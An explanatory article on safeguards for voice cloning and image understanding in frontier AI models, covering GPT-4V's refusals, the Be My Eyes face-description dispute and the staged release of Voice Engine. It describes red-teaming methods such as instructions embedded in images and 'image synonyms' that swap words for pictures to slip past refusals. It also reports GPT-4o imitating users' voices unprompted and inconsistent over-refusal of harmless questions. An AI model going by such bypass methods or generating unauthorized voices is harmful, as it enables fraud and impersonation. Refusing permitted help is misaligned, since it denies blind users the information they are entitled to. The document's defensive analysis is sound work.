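# Safeguards for voice generation and image understanding in frontier AI models

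## How models see, hear and speak, and where safeguards can be placed

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, at first only read and wrote text. Since 2023 their developers have released versions that also take in photographs and speech and answer in lifelike voices. Because faces and voices belong to particular people, these abilities brought risks that text models did not have, and developers set specific limits on them. For example, a model may refuse to name a stranger in a photo, or may speak only in voices its developer has approved. Much of the public information about these limits comes from system cards, documents in which developers report the risks, tests and safeguards of the models they release.

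### How a picture becomes input

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or a piece of a long one. Software turns each token into a list of numbers, and the network computes on those lists. To let the model process images, developers cut each image into small squares called patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and feed these lists to the network along with the lists for the text.

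OpenAI's newer models divide images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, according to its developer guide as of October 2026. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels therefore becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, which OpenAI bills as 1,229 tokens on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude models use 28-pixel squares, and the same image comes to 37 × 37 = 1,369 tokens by Anthropic's formula. Some settings shrink large images first, which can make small text unreadable.

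Image patches that show a face enter the network in the same way as patches that show a tree, so any special treatment of faces has to come from training or separate software. Writing in the picture also reaches the model, so an instruction on a photographed sheet of paper can act much like a typed one. According to OpenAI, file names and metadata do not reach the model. People who worry about their privacy remove the GPS coordinates that phones often store in a photo's metadata, but this does not stop a model from working out the location from a shop sign or the shape of the hills.

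### Two ways to build a voice assistant

Text comes in discrete units, whereas a recording is a continuous wave. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing in the wave separates the words from the other acoustic features. One second of speech carries part of a sentence along with the speaker's accent, mood and identity.

The older design is a chain of three models: speech recognition transcribes what the user said, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech (TTS) system reads the reply aloud in a synthetic voice. The first version of ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The chain is easy to build, but *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025), a survey, lists two drawbacks: each stage adds delay, and any word the first stage mishears is passed to the second as if it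 were correct. The transcript also keeps only the words, so tone is lost and a sarcastic "great idea" reads as praise.

In the chain, the voice is a separate input to the last stage. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains this for Voice Engine, the company's TTS model. The model receives a text and a 15-second sample of someone speaking. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result resembles how that speaker would say the text. The same model can therefore speak in almost any voice without retraining, and whoever controls the sample determines the voice. The language model earlier in the chain supplies the words but does not affect how they sound.

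A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without a written transcript in between. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, works this way, using one neural network for text, images and sound. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives an average response time of 320 milliseconds, about the pace of human conversation. These models need sound in units they can predict, and researchers have developed two main kinds. Phonetic tokens mostly record which speech sounds occur and discard much of what distinguishes the speaker. Audio codec tokens come from compression software designed to reconstruct a recording faithfully, so they keep the speaker's identity. Arora and colleagues note that developers often choose codec tokens where identity and acoustic detail matter.

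A model that generates speech directly can produce a voice nobody chose, because the voice is part of the output rather than a fixed setting. The model predicts that output piece by piece from the whole conversation so far, including the user's voice. A recording of two people talking could plausibly continue in either voice, and although training strongly favours the approved one, it doesn't guarantee it. During tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI observed rare cases in which the model emulated the user's voice without being asked. Output in any voice other than the approved one, whether or not someone requested it, is called unauthorized voice generation.

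The designs differ less clearly in how they listen. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two models that take in speech directly, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, with chains built on the same underlying language models. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its chain, but Qwen2-Audio did not. The models retained information about tone internally but failed to use it, and the chains did better in background noise. A model with direct access to sound therefore may not use everything in it. Newer models also mix the designs. GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time (full duplex) and hands harder questions to a separate model in the background.

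### What can go wrong

Impersonation is the most obvious danger. Voice cloning uses a sample of a person's voice to generate new speech that sounds like them. It can be used to commit fraud or to fabricate statements by public figures.

A model might also identify strangers from a photograph of their face (person identification) or from their voice (speaker identification). OpenAI describes speaker identification as a privacy risk, especially for private individuals, and as a possible surveillance tool. Geolocation, which uses the contents of a photograph to work out where it was taken, raises a similar concern, since a picture of someone's front garden may be enough to find their house.

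OpenAI separates two kinds of judgement about people. Ungrounded inference is a conclusion that the image or audio cannot support, such as a speaker's intelligence or religion judged from their voice. Sensitive trait attribution states a trait that the image or audio could plausibly support, such as an accent. The distinction matters when choosing a safeguard, because any answer about intelligence would be baseless, so the user loses little if the model refuses, while an answer about an accent may well be right and may be just what a language learner wants.

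Finally, a picture or recording can contain a request that the model would refuse if it were typed. The output can also do harm of its own. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech from GPT-4o because it judged that such content may affect people more when they hear it than when they read it.

### The layers of protection

Safeguards can start with the training data. OpenAI filters out explicit material and reduces personal information, and it has used digital fingerprints to remove images whose owners had opted out. If a private person's name never appears next to their face in the data, the model cannot recall it. But filtering does little against abilities that combine harmless knowledge, such as working out where a photo was taken from its road signs, plants and architecture. OpenAI says that most of its effective safety work happens after this first stage of training, because filters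 cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

The next safeguard is to train the model to refuse. In a later round of training, the developer shows the model examples of the behaviour it wants, such as declining to name a person from their face. Anthropic stated in its documentation, as of August 2025, that Claude will refuse to name people in images. Trained refusals extend to requests worded in ways that nobody listed in advance, and the refusals GPT-4o learned in text largely carried over to speech. But a trained model does not always refuse, and it keeps the underlying ability. OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence that poor recordings, background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened GPT-4o's safety behaviour.

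A developer can also limit users to a short list of preset voices, usually recorded with paid actors. In a chain, this prevents cloning almost completely, because users cannot submit a voice sample. In a speech-to-speech model, the limit is only as reliable as the training and checks that enforce it. In both designs, a fraudster can still use a preset voice to read out a script.

Input checks run before the model answers. OpenAI, for instance, blocks images of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Developers commonly check speech by transcribing it and running an existing text filter on the transcript. This catches forbidden content stated in plain words but misses whatever the transcript leaves out, including tone and whose voice is speaking. Input checks also cannot determine a user's intentions, because a stalker and a nostalgic traveller may upload the same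 photo with the same question.

Output checks examine what the model produces, so they don't depend on how the user phrased the request. The usual tool is an output classifier, a separate model that can block the main model's output. GPT-4o has one that detects speech in an unapproved voice. A speaking model needs both a voice check and a text filter on the transcript, because the filter would miss a cloned voice saying something innocent, and the voice check would miss a dangerous instruction spoken in an approved voice.

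A chain lets the developer check a whole answer before the listener hears any of it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, recommends a chain to those who want to run policy checks on the text and approve an answer before generating speech. Safeguards are weaker in a full-duplex model because it doesn't pause for such a check. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a system that checks speech during the conversation and can steer the reply, interrupt it, play a safety message or end the call, but the listener may already have heard some of the words by then.

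Another safeguard is to limit who may use an ability. In 2024 OpenAI offered custom voices only to a small set of partners, who agreed to get explicit approval from the original speakers and to tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. This keeps out casual abusers, but it depends on the partners being honest and on other companies not selling the same thing. It is also no use for a mass product such as ChatGPT. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation.

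Monitoring can reveal patterns that no single request shows. For example, one account might ask four hundred times where photos of the same woman were taken, with each question looking harmless on its own. The developer can then close the account, but some of the damage will already have been done. The developer also cannot monitor models that people run on their own machines.

The last layer is provenance marking, a watermark or attached record showing that AI made the content. On July 31, 2026, OpenAI added a watermark called SynthID to supported GPT-Live audio, along with a public tool that detects it. A mark helps a journalist or a court trace a clip later, but it does not stop anyone from making the clip, and a person who answers a scam call will not run a detector first. A clip without a mark may still be AI-made, because other systems may not add one.

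Because these layers stack, a test result means little unless the tester says which layers were on. OpenAI reports that the red teamers for GPT-Live, who tried to make the system misbehave, worked with all system-level protections off. They therefore measured only the trained behaviour. Members of the public using the finished product usually cannot tell which layer stopped a request.

### How a program compares two voices

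Speaker verification checks whether two recordings come from the same person. It is the natural basis for checking a model's voice, and an outside tester could also use it to find out whether a synthetic voice resembles a real one. Speaker verification has three steps.

1. A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The network has learned from many speakers to give similar lists to clips of the same person, whatever the words.
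2. A program computes how similar the two lists are. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them: multiply the lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists. Identical directions give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.
3. The program compares the result with a threshold. At or above it, the recordings count as a match.

Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose recording A gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and recording B gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 = 0.96. Recording C gives (0, 0.6, 0.8), and its similarity to A is 0.48. With a threshold of 0.6, A matches B but not C.

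Actual scores overlap, because a person with a cold sounds unlike themselves and siblings sound alike. Suppose that ten pairs of clips from the same speaker score 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.47, and that ten pairs from different speakers score 0.69, 0.61, 0.52, 0.44, 0.39, 0.33, 0.28, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.08. The errors then depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | False matches (of 10 different-speaker pairs) | False rejections (of 10 same-speaker pairs) |
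|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 3 |

A check that compares a model's output with its preset voice can make two kinds of error. A false match lets a stranger's voice through, and a false rejection cuts off a call when nothing was wrong. No threshold removes both, so a developer most concerned about cloning will set a high threshold and accept some dropped calls.

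Researchers often summarise such a system by its equal error rate, the error at the threshold where both rates are the same. It is 20% in the example, and guessing gives 50%. Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, used this measure to test how much a speech-to-speech model retains about who is talking. They trained a verification system on the internal numbers of two research models. The equal error rate was 6.4% for Moshi, so the speaker's identity was easy to recover. It was 28.5% for SALM-Duplex, whose listening component came from speech recognition, and fell to 11.2% when the researchers replaced that component with one built to reconstruct sound.

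The recordings were of people reading aloud, and the researchers had access to the models' internals, which customers of a commercial product do not. Still, the result suggests that a model that declines to identify a speaker may have relevant information that it does not reveal. Naming the speaker also requires a collection of known voices to compare against, and a larger collection produces more false matches. With 10,000 stored voices and a false-match rate of 0.1%, one clip would produce about ten wrong names.

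### How to read the scores

Developers report the performance of refusals and classifiers in a handful of measures, which all come from the same four counts. Imagine a test of 1,000 requests, of which 100 are disallowed:

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Allowed requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The refusal rate is the share of disallowed requests that the model refuses, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The over-refusal rate is the share of allowed requests that it refuses, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Both figures are needed because a model that refuses everything has a 100% refusal rate. Some system cards replace the over-refusal rate with the share of allowed requests that the model answers, here 95%, so that higher is better for both figures.

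Precision and recall can be calculated by treating each refusal as a classifier's alarm. Precision is the share of refusals that are correct (90 of 135, or 67%). Recall is the share of real cases that the model refuses (90 of 100, or 90%), which equals the refusal rate in this table.

Precision, the share of refusals that are correct, depends heavily on how common disallowed requests are. Suppose a system refuses 90% of disallowed requests and 5% of harmless ones. If only 100 of 100,000 requests are disallowed, it refuses 90 of those and 4,995 harmless ones, so its precision is below 2%. A developer's test set usually contains a much higher share of violations than everyday traffic, so a product with high published precision can still be wrong in most of its refusals.

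## 2023: GPT-4 gains image input, with limits on what it says about people

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that could accept images as well as text. For the next six months, most users could give it only text, while OpenAI tested image input with selected partners and worked out what the model should refuse to do with photographs. The company published its findings on September 25, 2023, in the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, which uses the name GPT-4V for GPT-4 with vision. MediaPost reported that ChatGPT Plus and Enterprise customers would get image input within two weeks.

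OpenAI had finished training the model in 2022. The model first learned to predict the next word in documents, using text and images from the internet and licensed sources. OpenAI then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes a model towards answers that human trainers prefer. Pictures of famous people appear all over the web next to their names, so the model learned to recognise some faces without OpenAI adding this as a feature, and OpenAI had to suppress the ability. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI policy researcher, said the model could recognise the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not its other employees, according to *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a July 2023 New York Times article republished by Deccan Herald.

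### Trials with blind users and developers

The first large trial took place at Be My Eyes, a Danish company whose app connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers. A small group of its employees began testing in early February, according to *Be My Eyes*, OpenAI's page about the partnership. From March to early August, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the resulting tool, Be My AI, which describes photos taken with the user's phone. By September, 16,000 people were testing it and requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day.

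Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand and an early tester, photographed the dispensers in a hotel bathroom and learned which held shampoo, conditioner and shower gel. But the tool also described nonexistent buttons on a remote control, and it gave another tester a very confident description of a menu item that wasn't there. Be My Eyes reported that such errors became rarer and less severe during the trial. OpenAI published no counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

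Because errors remained, Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing a street. It also let them switch to a human volunteer at any point. Such warnings probably have a limited effect, since these are some of the tasks blind people most need help with. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used a similar app built on GPT-4o, a later model. The participants asked it about medicines, dosages and food safety, among other things. The app answered 22.2% of their requests incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. In one case it gave a dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg, an error a blind user has little chance of noticing.

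OpenAI also gave access to more than a thousand alpha testers over three months. It sampled their traffic from July and August 2023 to see how often people asked the model to identify someone, give medical advice or solve a CAPTCHA. In 20% of the sampled prompts, users wanted a general explanation or description, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?" The same question may be about a mushroom, a monument or a neighbour, so a text-only filter cannot pick out the risky cases. OpenAI used the sample to refine its tests and safeguards but did not publish how common each risky type of request was.

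### Three kinds of refusal

OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse three kinds of request about people in images:

- **Identity.** The model should not name a person in a photo. It should also refuse to judge whether two photos show the same person, which would let a user identify a stranger by comparing the picture with a named one.
- **Sensitive traits.** The model should not state a person's age or race, for example.
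- **Ungrounded inferences.** The model should not answer questions such as "who is more dangerous?" or "what job does she have?"

The rule on ungrounded inferences came partly from what red teamers saw in early versions of the model. When they asked it to choose between several options and explain its choice, it often produced stereotypes. When they asked it to advise a woman in a picture, it talked about body weight and body positivity, which the question had not raised. OpenAI called its blanket refusal "a conservative approach" and hoped to allow answers in low-risk situations later. To train the refusal, OpenAI paired human-reviewed examples from the red-teaming sessions with the desired answer. If a user uploads a portrait and asks about the person's personality type, the model should reply, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

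Another set of training examples dealt with requests that become harmful only when picture and text come together. OpenAI already had a collection of written requests that a model should refuse, and it converted them in four steps:

1. GPT-4 picked the two most harmful short phrases in each request.
2. OpenAI replaced each chosen phrase with an image from the web. A question about how to kill people became "how do i", a picture of a knife, "the", and a picture of people.
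3. Human reviewers removed examples in which the picture no longer carried the meaning of the phrase.
4. OpenAI combined the remaining examples with various system messages, the background instructions that a developer gives a model, so that the refusal would hold in different products.

OpenAI calls the substituted pictures "image synonyms." It also used them in its tests on self-harm, erotic and violent material, to make sure that replacing a word with a picture did not easily bypass the existing refusals.

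A filter that reads only typed text would miss a screenshot of a forbidden question, so OpenAI ran uploaded images through optical character recognition (OCR), software that extracts written words, and scored those words with its moderation system. OCR cannot catch a picture of a knife used in place of a verb, so it complements the training on image synonyms. A separate check, carried over from OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, looked for explicit uploads.

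### The published figures

OpenAI tested these measures itself and published the following results:

| Test | Result at launch | What OpenAI measured |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to identify a person | More than 98% refused | Photos of celebrities, politicians and employees |
| Requests for illicit advice | 97.2% refused | Answers after the extra training |
| Requests for ungrounded inferences | 100% refused | Answers after the extra training |
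| Screenshots of disallowed text | 100% refused | The trained model and the refusal system together |
| Refusal style, illicit advice | 72.2%, up from 44.4% | Share of refusals that were short and concise |
| Refusal style, ungrounded inferences | 50%, up from 7.5% | Share of refusals that were short and concise |

These figures describe a model that is now several generations old. Even for 2023 they are hard to interpret, because OpenAI did not state how many prompts it used, and a rate such as 98% depends on which requests the testers chose. The 97.2% figure means the model answered roughly one illicit request in 36.

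OpenAI also reported that it had reduced the model's accuracy at identifying people to 0%. The model chose among five options in this test, so blind guessing would score about 20%. A score of zero therefore reflects refusals and does not show that the model had lost the ability to recognise faces. In an appendix, OpenAI reported how well the model could match photos of the same person and name prominent celebrities and politicians.

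The style scores were the weakest. OpenAI counted a refusal as correct in style only if it was short, and half of the refusals to make ungrounded inferences still failed that test at launch. Length matters because a long refusal can do some of the harm it is meant to prevent, for instance by discussing why someone might look dangerous before declining to judge.

OpenAI said it had added refusals for "most instances" of requests about sensitive traits, but it published no refusal rate. Outside researchers soon found that the model refused such questions inconsistently. *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* (Wu, Wang et al., 2023) tested it on questions about everyday photos, selected from an existing test set for words related to gender, race or age. GPT-4V refused 10 of 20 gender questions, 4 of 11 race questions and 4 of 25 age questions. Eight of the ten refused gender questions asked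 directly for someone's gender, as expected under OpenAI's rule. The other refusals are harder to explain. The model would not say which side of the photo "the male person" was on, but it did say which side "the female pedestrian" was on. It also refused to say what an "old lady" was wearing.

The samples were small, so the exact shares mean little, but the paired examples show that the model applied the rule inconsistently. It refused some harmless questions because of a single word, and a user couldn't have predicted which ones. Later tests of GPT-4V also found that refusals depended on who was in the picture. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals* (2024) reported that when asked for keywords about people in images, the model refused more than 20% of the time if the image showed an obese person. The researchers could not determine the cause from outside,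 but they suspected a filter was blocking toxic answers. If so, the refusals kept users from seeing insults but did not remove the underlying bias from the model.

### Mixed results from red teaming

OpenAI also hired outside experts to test the model in areas where a refusal rate would reveal little. They mostly found that it was unreliable. Testers with medical training found that the model sometimes answered a question about a scan correctly and sometimes answered the same question wrongly. It could also confuse left and right. Doctors view a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image shows the left side of the body, and a reader who misses this may place a disease on the wrong side. OpenAI concluded that the model was not fit for any medical use.

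Later research by radiologists supported that warning. In a test described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), GPT-4V correctly answered 69% of image questions about the chest but only 2 of 10 in nuclear medicine. In one case it failed to mention an obvious lesion on the left adrenal gland, described a liver lesion that did not exist, and still chose the right answer. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and Zhou, 2024) likewise found that the model matched physicians on multiple-choice questions while giving flawed reasoning, so scoring only the final answers would have missed problems in both studies.

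GPT-4V misidentified fentanyl, carfentanil and cocaine from drawings of their molecular structure, though it sometimes recognised poisonous mushrooms. It also gave instructions for making isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid, but they contained errors. OpenAI argued that these errors limited how useful the model was for dangerous work. That was a reasonable description of the risk in 2023, but errors don't offer lasting protection, because better models make fewer of them.

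The model did not always recognize hate symbols or refuse requests involving them. It usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but not always when the names or symbols were less familiar. Given only a picture of certain hate figures, it sometimes wrote songs or poems praising them. It gave the medieval meaning of the Templar cross but missed that hate groups in the United States had adopted it. OpenAI added refusals for some obviously harmful cases and acknowledged that it had not covered them all.

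### Finding places and solving CAPTCHAs

OpenAI also used public datasets to test geolocation and CAPTCHA solving. It reported that GPT-4V could generally identify where a photo was taken only to the level of the city, and argued that this made people less likely to find someone's exact location with the model alone. A user who knows the city can still narrow the search with a map or a street-level photo service. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, a later model, identified the right country for 83% of photos and the right city for 12%.

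OpenAI was concerned about CAPTCHA solving because it would let programs into services meant for people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton University, gave the chatbot a CAPTCHA during the limited release of 2023. It read both distorted words correctly, even though the same answer included an explanation that CAPTCHAs exist to keep out "automated bots like me".

### The dispute over faces

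The hardest decision was what to say about faces, because the people who had helped test the product wanted the information that OpenAI planned to withhold. By July 2023, the Be My Eyes app had stopped describing faces to Mosen and told him it had obscured them for privacy reasons. He objected that he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

Other companies were at least as strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported that Google's chatbot Bard deleted uploaded photos of people and Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred faces. Yet Google's visual search recognised Altman from a photo, and Bing Chat suggested other services that might identify the person whose face it had blurred. The restrictions therefore stopped the chatbots from recognising faces but did not make it much harder for a determined user to identify someone.

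The limits became tighter in September. David Redmond, writing for Vision Ireland, an organisation for people with sight loss, reported that the app had gone from blurring faces to blocking any image that contained one. A user could no longer get a description of a lake if a friend was standing in front of it. Angry arguments broke out in Facebook groups, and many users blamed Be My Eyes.

The company responded on September 18 with *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), a statement in which it largely sided with users. It agreed that identifying a person raised complicated legal issues, but distinguished this from basic description. It argued that without descriptions, blind people had trouble checking their own appearance and enjoying family photos and social media, and missed details in films and other media that everyone around them could see. The next morning Be My Eyes updated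 its privacy policy, and soon afterwards the app was describing faces again. When Redmond asked the chief executive what had changed, he confirmed only that the feature was working.

OpenAI accepted much of this argument. In the system card, it acknowledged that testers were asking for what a sighted person learns "simply by standing in any public space or looking in a mirror". It also had reasons for caution, some stronger than others.

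One concern was privacy, because a person in the background of a photo has not agreed to let an AI system analyse their face. But in the older Be My Eyes service, a volunteer who is also a stranger sees the same face. According to Braille Monitor (2024), the company's chief executive told a blind audience that some users avoided calling volunteers because they didn't want a stranger to see, for instance, their messy kitchen. For the person in the photo, a short description from a machine is not obviously worse than a look from a stranger. The stronger concern is scale, because one AI system can process millions of faces, far more than a volunteer could see.

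Privacy is a much better argument against naming people, and the tool's descriptions did not always leave names out. Redmond wrote that it once gave him someone's name when he hadn't asked for it. He didn't say whether the person was famous or whether the name was visible in the picture, so the case proves little by itself. Still, it points to a gap in OpenAI's test, which measured how the model responded to requests for a name and would have missed a name given unprompted.

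The legal concern was consent. Illinois and European countries require companies to get it before using biometric information, such as a faceprint (a set of measurements that distinguishes one face from others). An app can ask its own user for consent but cannot practically ask everyone in the user's photos. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* gave the same explanation for OpenAI's hesitation, drawing on the New York Times interview. OpenAI mentioned privacy "and the laws that govern them" without naming a statute, and Be My Eyes wrote of an "emerging patchwork" of laws. Neither explained whether describing a face without measuring or matching it would count as using biometric information, although the blind testers' request depended on that point.

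The last concern was error and bias. Agarwal warned that the model might invent a name for someone "on the threshold of being famous", or mistake one technology executive for another. Earlier face-analysis systems had also worked less well for some racial groups than for others. OpenAI tested GPT-4V for this and found that it recognised race, gender and age with similar accuracy across groups. OpenAI restricted such answers anyway, because an equally accurate system can still cause harm depending on how people use it. An employer who sorts applicants by apparent age does wrong even if every estimate is correct. This reasoning supports a restriction in a general chatbot, but it is weaker when a blind person wants to know what a friend looks like.

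### The compromise and what it left open

OpenAI decided to let Be My AI describe people's faces and features but not name anyone, and to restrict the general release of ChatGPT further. In its launch announcement, quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI wrote that it had taken "technical measures" to limit ChatGPT's statements about people, citing accuracy and privacy. The company described the arrangement for Be My Eyes as work in progress and did not explain how it would enforce the difference.

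The exception gave blind users much of what they had asked for. For *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 users of Be My AI and found that it described people's gender, age, appearance and ethnicity. One participant was glad to learn from a photo that her friend was East Asian, which sighted people would have noticed at once. The tool also made the errors that OpenAI had feared. It mistook a hidden ponytail for short hair and got the person's gender wrong, and it called someone "an old woman" because of grey hair. A participant suggested that it say "a woman with grey hair" instead, which would let users judge the person's age themselves.

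OpenAI ended the system card with open questions, including whether a model should identify public figures such as Alan Turing, the mathematician who died in 1954. A user on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *Person identification evaluations*, complained that refusing to recognise prominent, long-dead people protected nobody. Another replied that someone would then have to decide who counts as prominent, and that refusing everyone was simpler. OpenAI was also considering an opt-out for well-known people, like the one Google offered for its celebrity recognition tool. An opt-out would cover living people who object, but OpenAI would still need a list of people famous enough to be named by default.

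OpenAI also asked whether models should be allowed to infer gender, race or emotions from images. At least some models have since begun to answer more questions about people. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of six models, recorded refusal rates of no more than 1.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in any of five demographic groups.

OpenAI also asked whether visually impaired people should receive special consideration. This is fairly easy in a dedicated app, because most of its users are blind or have low vision and the developer can set separate rules for it. A blind person who uses ChatGPT directly gets the general rules. If OpenAI relaxed those rules for anyone who claimed to be blind, a person trying to learn about a stranger could make the same claim.

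## Late 2022 to mid-2024: Large developers build voice cloning and withhold it

While OpenAI was deciding what GPT-4 could say about faces, it was also deciding who should be able to clone voices. It had developed Voice Engine, its text-to-speech model, in late 2022. Over the next year and a half, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all showed that they could imitate a stranger's voice from a few seconds of audio, but none of them made voice cloning available to the public. ElevenLabs, a much smaller company, sold it to anyone.

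### How Voice Engine copies a voice

OpenAI trained Voice Engine on recordings paired with transcripts. The model learned to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make when reading a given text, across many voices, accents and speaking styles. To copy a new voice, it needs only a text and a 15-second sample of that voice. The sample guides diffusion, the process the model uses to turn random noise into speech.

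Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *VALL-E 2*, a Microsoft paper, that early attempts to copy unfamiliar voices often needed extra training on each speaker. This training takes time and computing power for every voice, and it gives the developer an obvious moment to ask whether the speaker has agreed. Voice Engine needs no extra training, only a 15-second clip of each speaker, and many people have already posted that much speech online.

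### A release in stages

OpenAI first tested the model internally on a mix of public and private voice samples. It kept the results for testing and did not use them to train its products. In the summer of 2023 it demonstrated the technology to senior policymakers from around the world and discussed the risks with them.

OpenAI first used Voice Engine publicly in September 2023, to read ChatGPT's replies aloud. It had started looking for voices in May, with the help of talent agencies, casting directors and industry advisers, and had chosen professional actors. In November it let other companies use the model in their own software through an API. Customers could choose from six preset voices, and OpenAI later said that each came from a 15-second clip recorded by an actor.

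The preset voices were therefore also clones, made with the actors' cooperation. OpenAI had already put its cloning model in a mass-market product and withheld only the option to supply a new voice sample.

OpenAI began privately testing custom voices with a small group of partners in late 2023. It disclosed the tests on March 29, 2024, in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). The company had applied to trademark the technology's name, Voice Engine, just over a week earlier, according to AP News' *OpenAI reveals Voice Engine* (2024), so it was probably at least considering a product.

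The partners used the model for different purposes. Age of Learning, an education company, recorded teaching material and answered pupils aloud. HeyGen translated videos while keeping the speaker's voice and native accent. Dimagi gave community health workers spoken feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Livox, which makes communication devices for people who cannot speak, offered its users less robotic voices. Doctors at Lifespan, a health system in Rhode Island, restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a vascular brain tumour, using a sample from a video she had recorded for a school project.

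### The partners' conditions

OpenAI set these rules for the preview:

- Partners could not impersonate a person or organisation without consent or a legal right to do so.
- The original speaker had to give explicit and informed consent.
- Partners could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices.
- Partners had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated.
- OpenAI added a watermark to the audio so that it could trace where a clip came from.
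- OpenAI monitored how partners used the model.

The first four are promises by the partners. OpenAI did not say how it checked that a speaker had agreed, and it published no figures on how often the watermark survived editing or what the monitoring caught. This may have been good enough for a handful of known companies, since OpenAI could cut off a partner that broke its promises. It would not work with thousands of anonymous customers, and OpenAI acknowledged this by naming two further safeguards that any broad release should have.

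OpenAI proposed a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice to the service, and a "no-go voice list" that would detect and block new voices that sounded too much like prominent figures. It didn't explain how such a list would work, but the natural method is to use speaker verification to compare each new sample with every voice on the list.

Checking customers' voices against a long list of public figures can block many customers by mistake. Suppose the list holds 1,000 people and the software wrongly matches two different people in 0.1% of comparisons. If the errors are independent, an ordinary customer has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of passing every comparison. The other 63% would be unable to copy their own voices. A false-match rate of 0.01% would still block about 10% of customers, and the stricter threshold needed to reach it would let more imitations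 through. The list also wouldn't protect private people, such as a grandson whose voice a scammer copies to deceive his grandmother over the phone.

OpenAI also asked banks to phase out voice authentication, in which a customer gets into an account by speaking. This change was already overdue, since a reporter at Vice had used an ElevenLabs clone of his own voice to get into his bank account in early 2023. OpenAI also called for policies to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive AI content, and faster development of ways to trace where recordings come from.

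### Meta and Microsoft publish research and keep the models

Meta announced Voicebox on June 16, 2023. *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that learns by filling gaps. During training, the researchers hid part of a recording and had the model reconstruct it from the surrounding sound and the full transcript. They trained one version on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks and another on 50,000 hours in six languages. The same process can clone a voice. The user supplies a short clip and the text of a new sentence, and the model treats the sentence as a gap and fills it in a matching voice. Two seconds of audio are enough, according to Meta AI's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023).

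In the same announcement, Meta AI said it would not release the model or its code because they could be misused. It shared the paper and audio samples to balance openness with responsibility. The Independent noted that the company did not name specific harms. Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), a shorter post for the general public, listed uses such as removing a dog's barking from a recording but did not mention the risks or the decision to withhold the model. The Stack pointed out that the decision was unusual for Meta, which had released its LLaMA language models under a non-commercial research licence a few months earlier.

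Meta AI offered one safeguard for the future, a classifier it called "highly effective" at telling real speech from Voicebox output. The paper gives a more complicated picture. The classifier was right every time when it compared Voicebox audio with original recordings. But Le and colleagues found that it could just as easily tell original recordings from genuine speech that they had converted to a compact form and back again. It was most likely detecting traces of the vocoder, the software that performs the last step of turning the compact form into sound. They then ran a fairer test in which the real speech had passed through a vocoder too:

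| Share of the clip that Voicebox generated | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70.4% | 71.4% | 68.0% |
| 50% | 80.9% | 79.6% | 83.1% |
| 90% | 90.7% | 88.1% | 94.2% |

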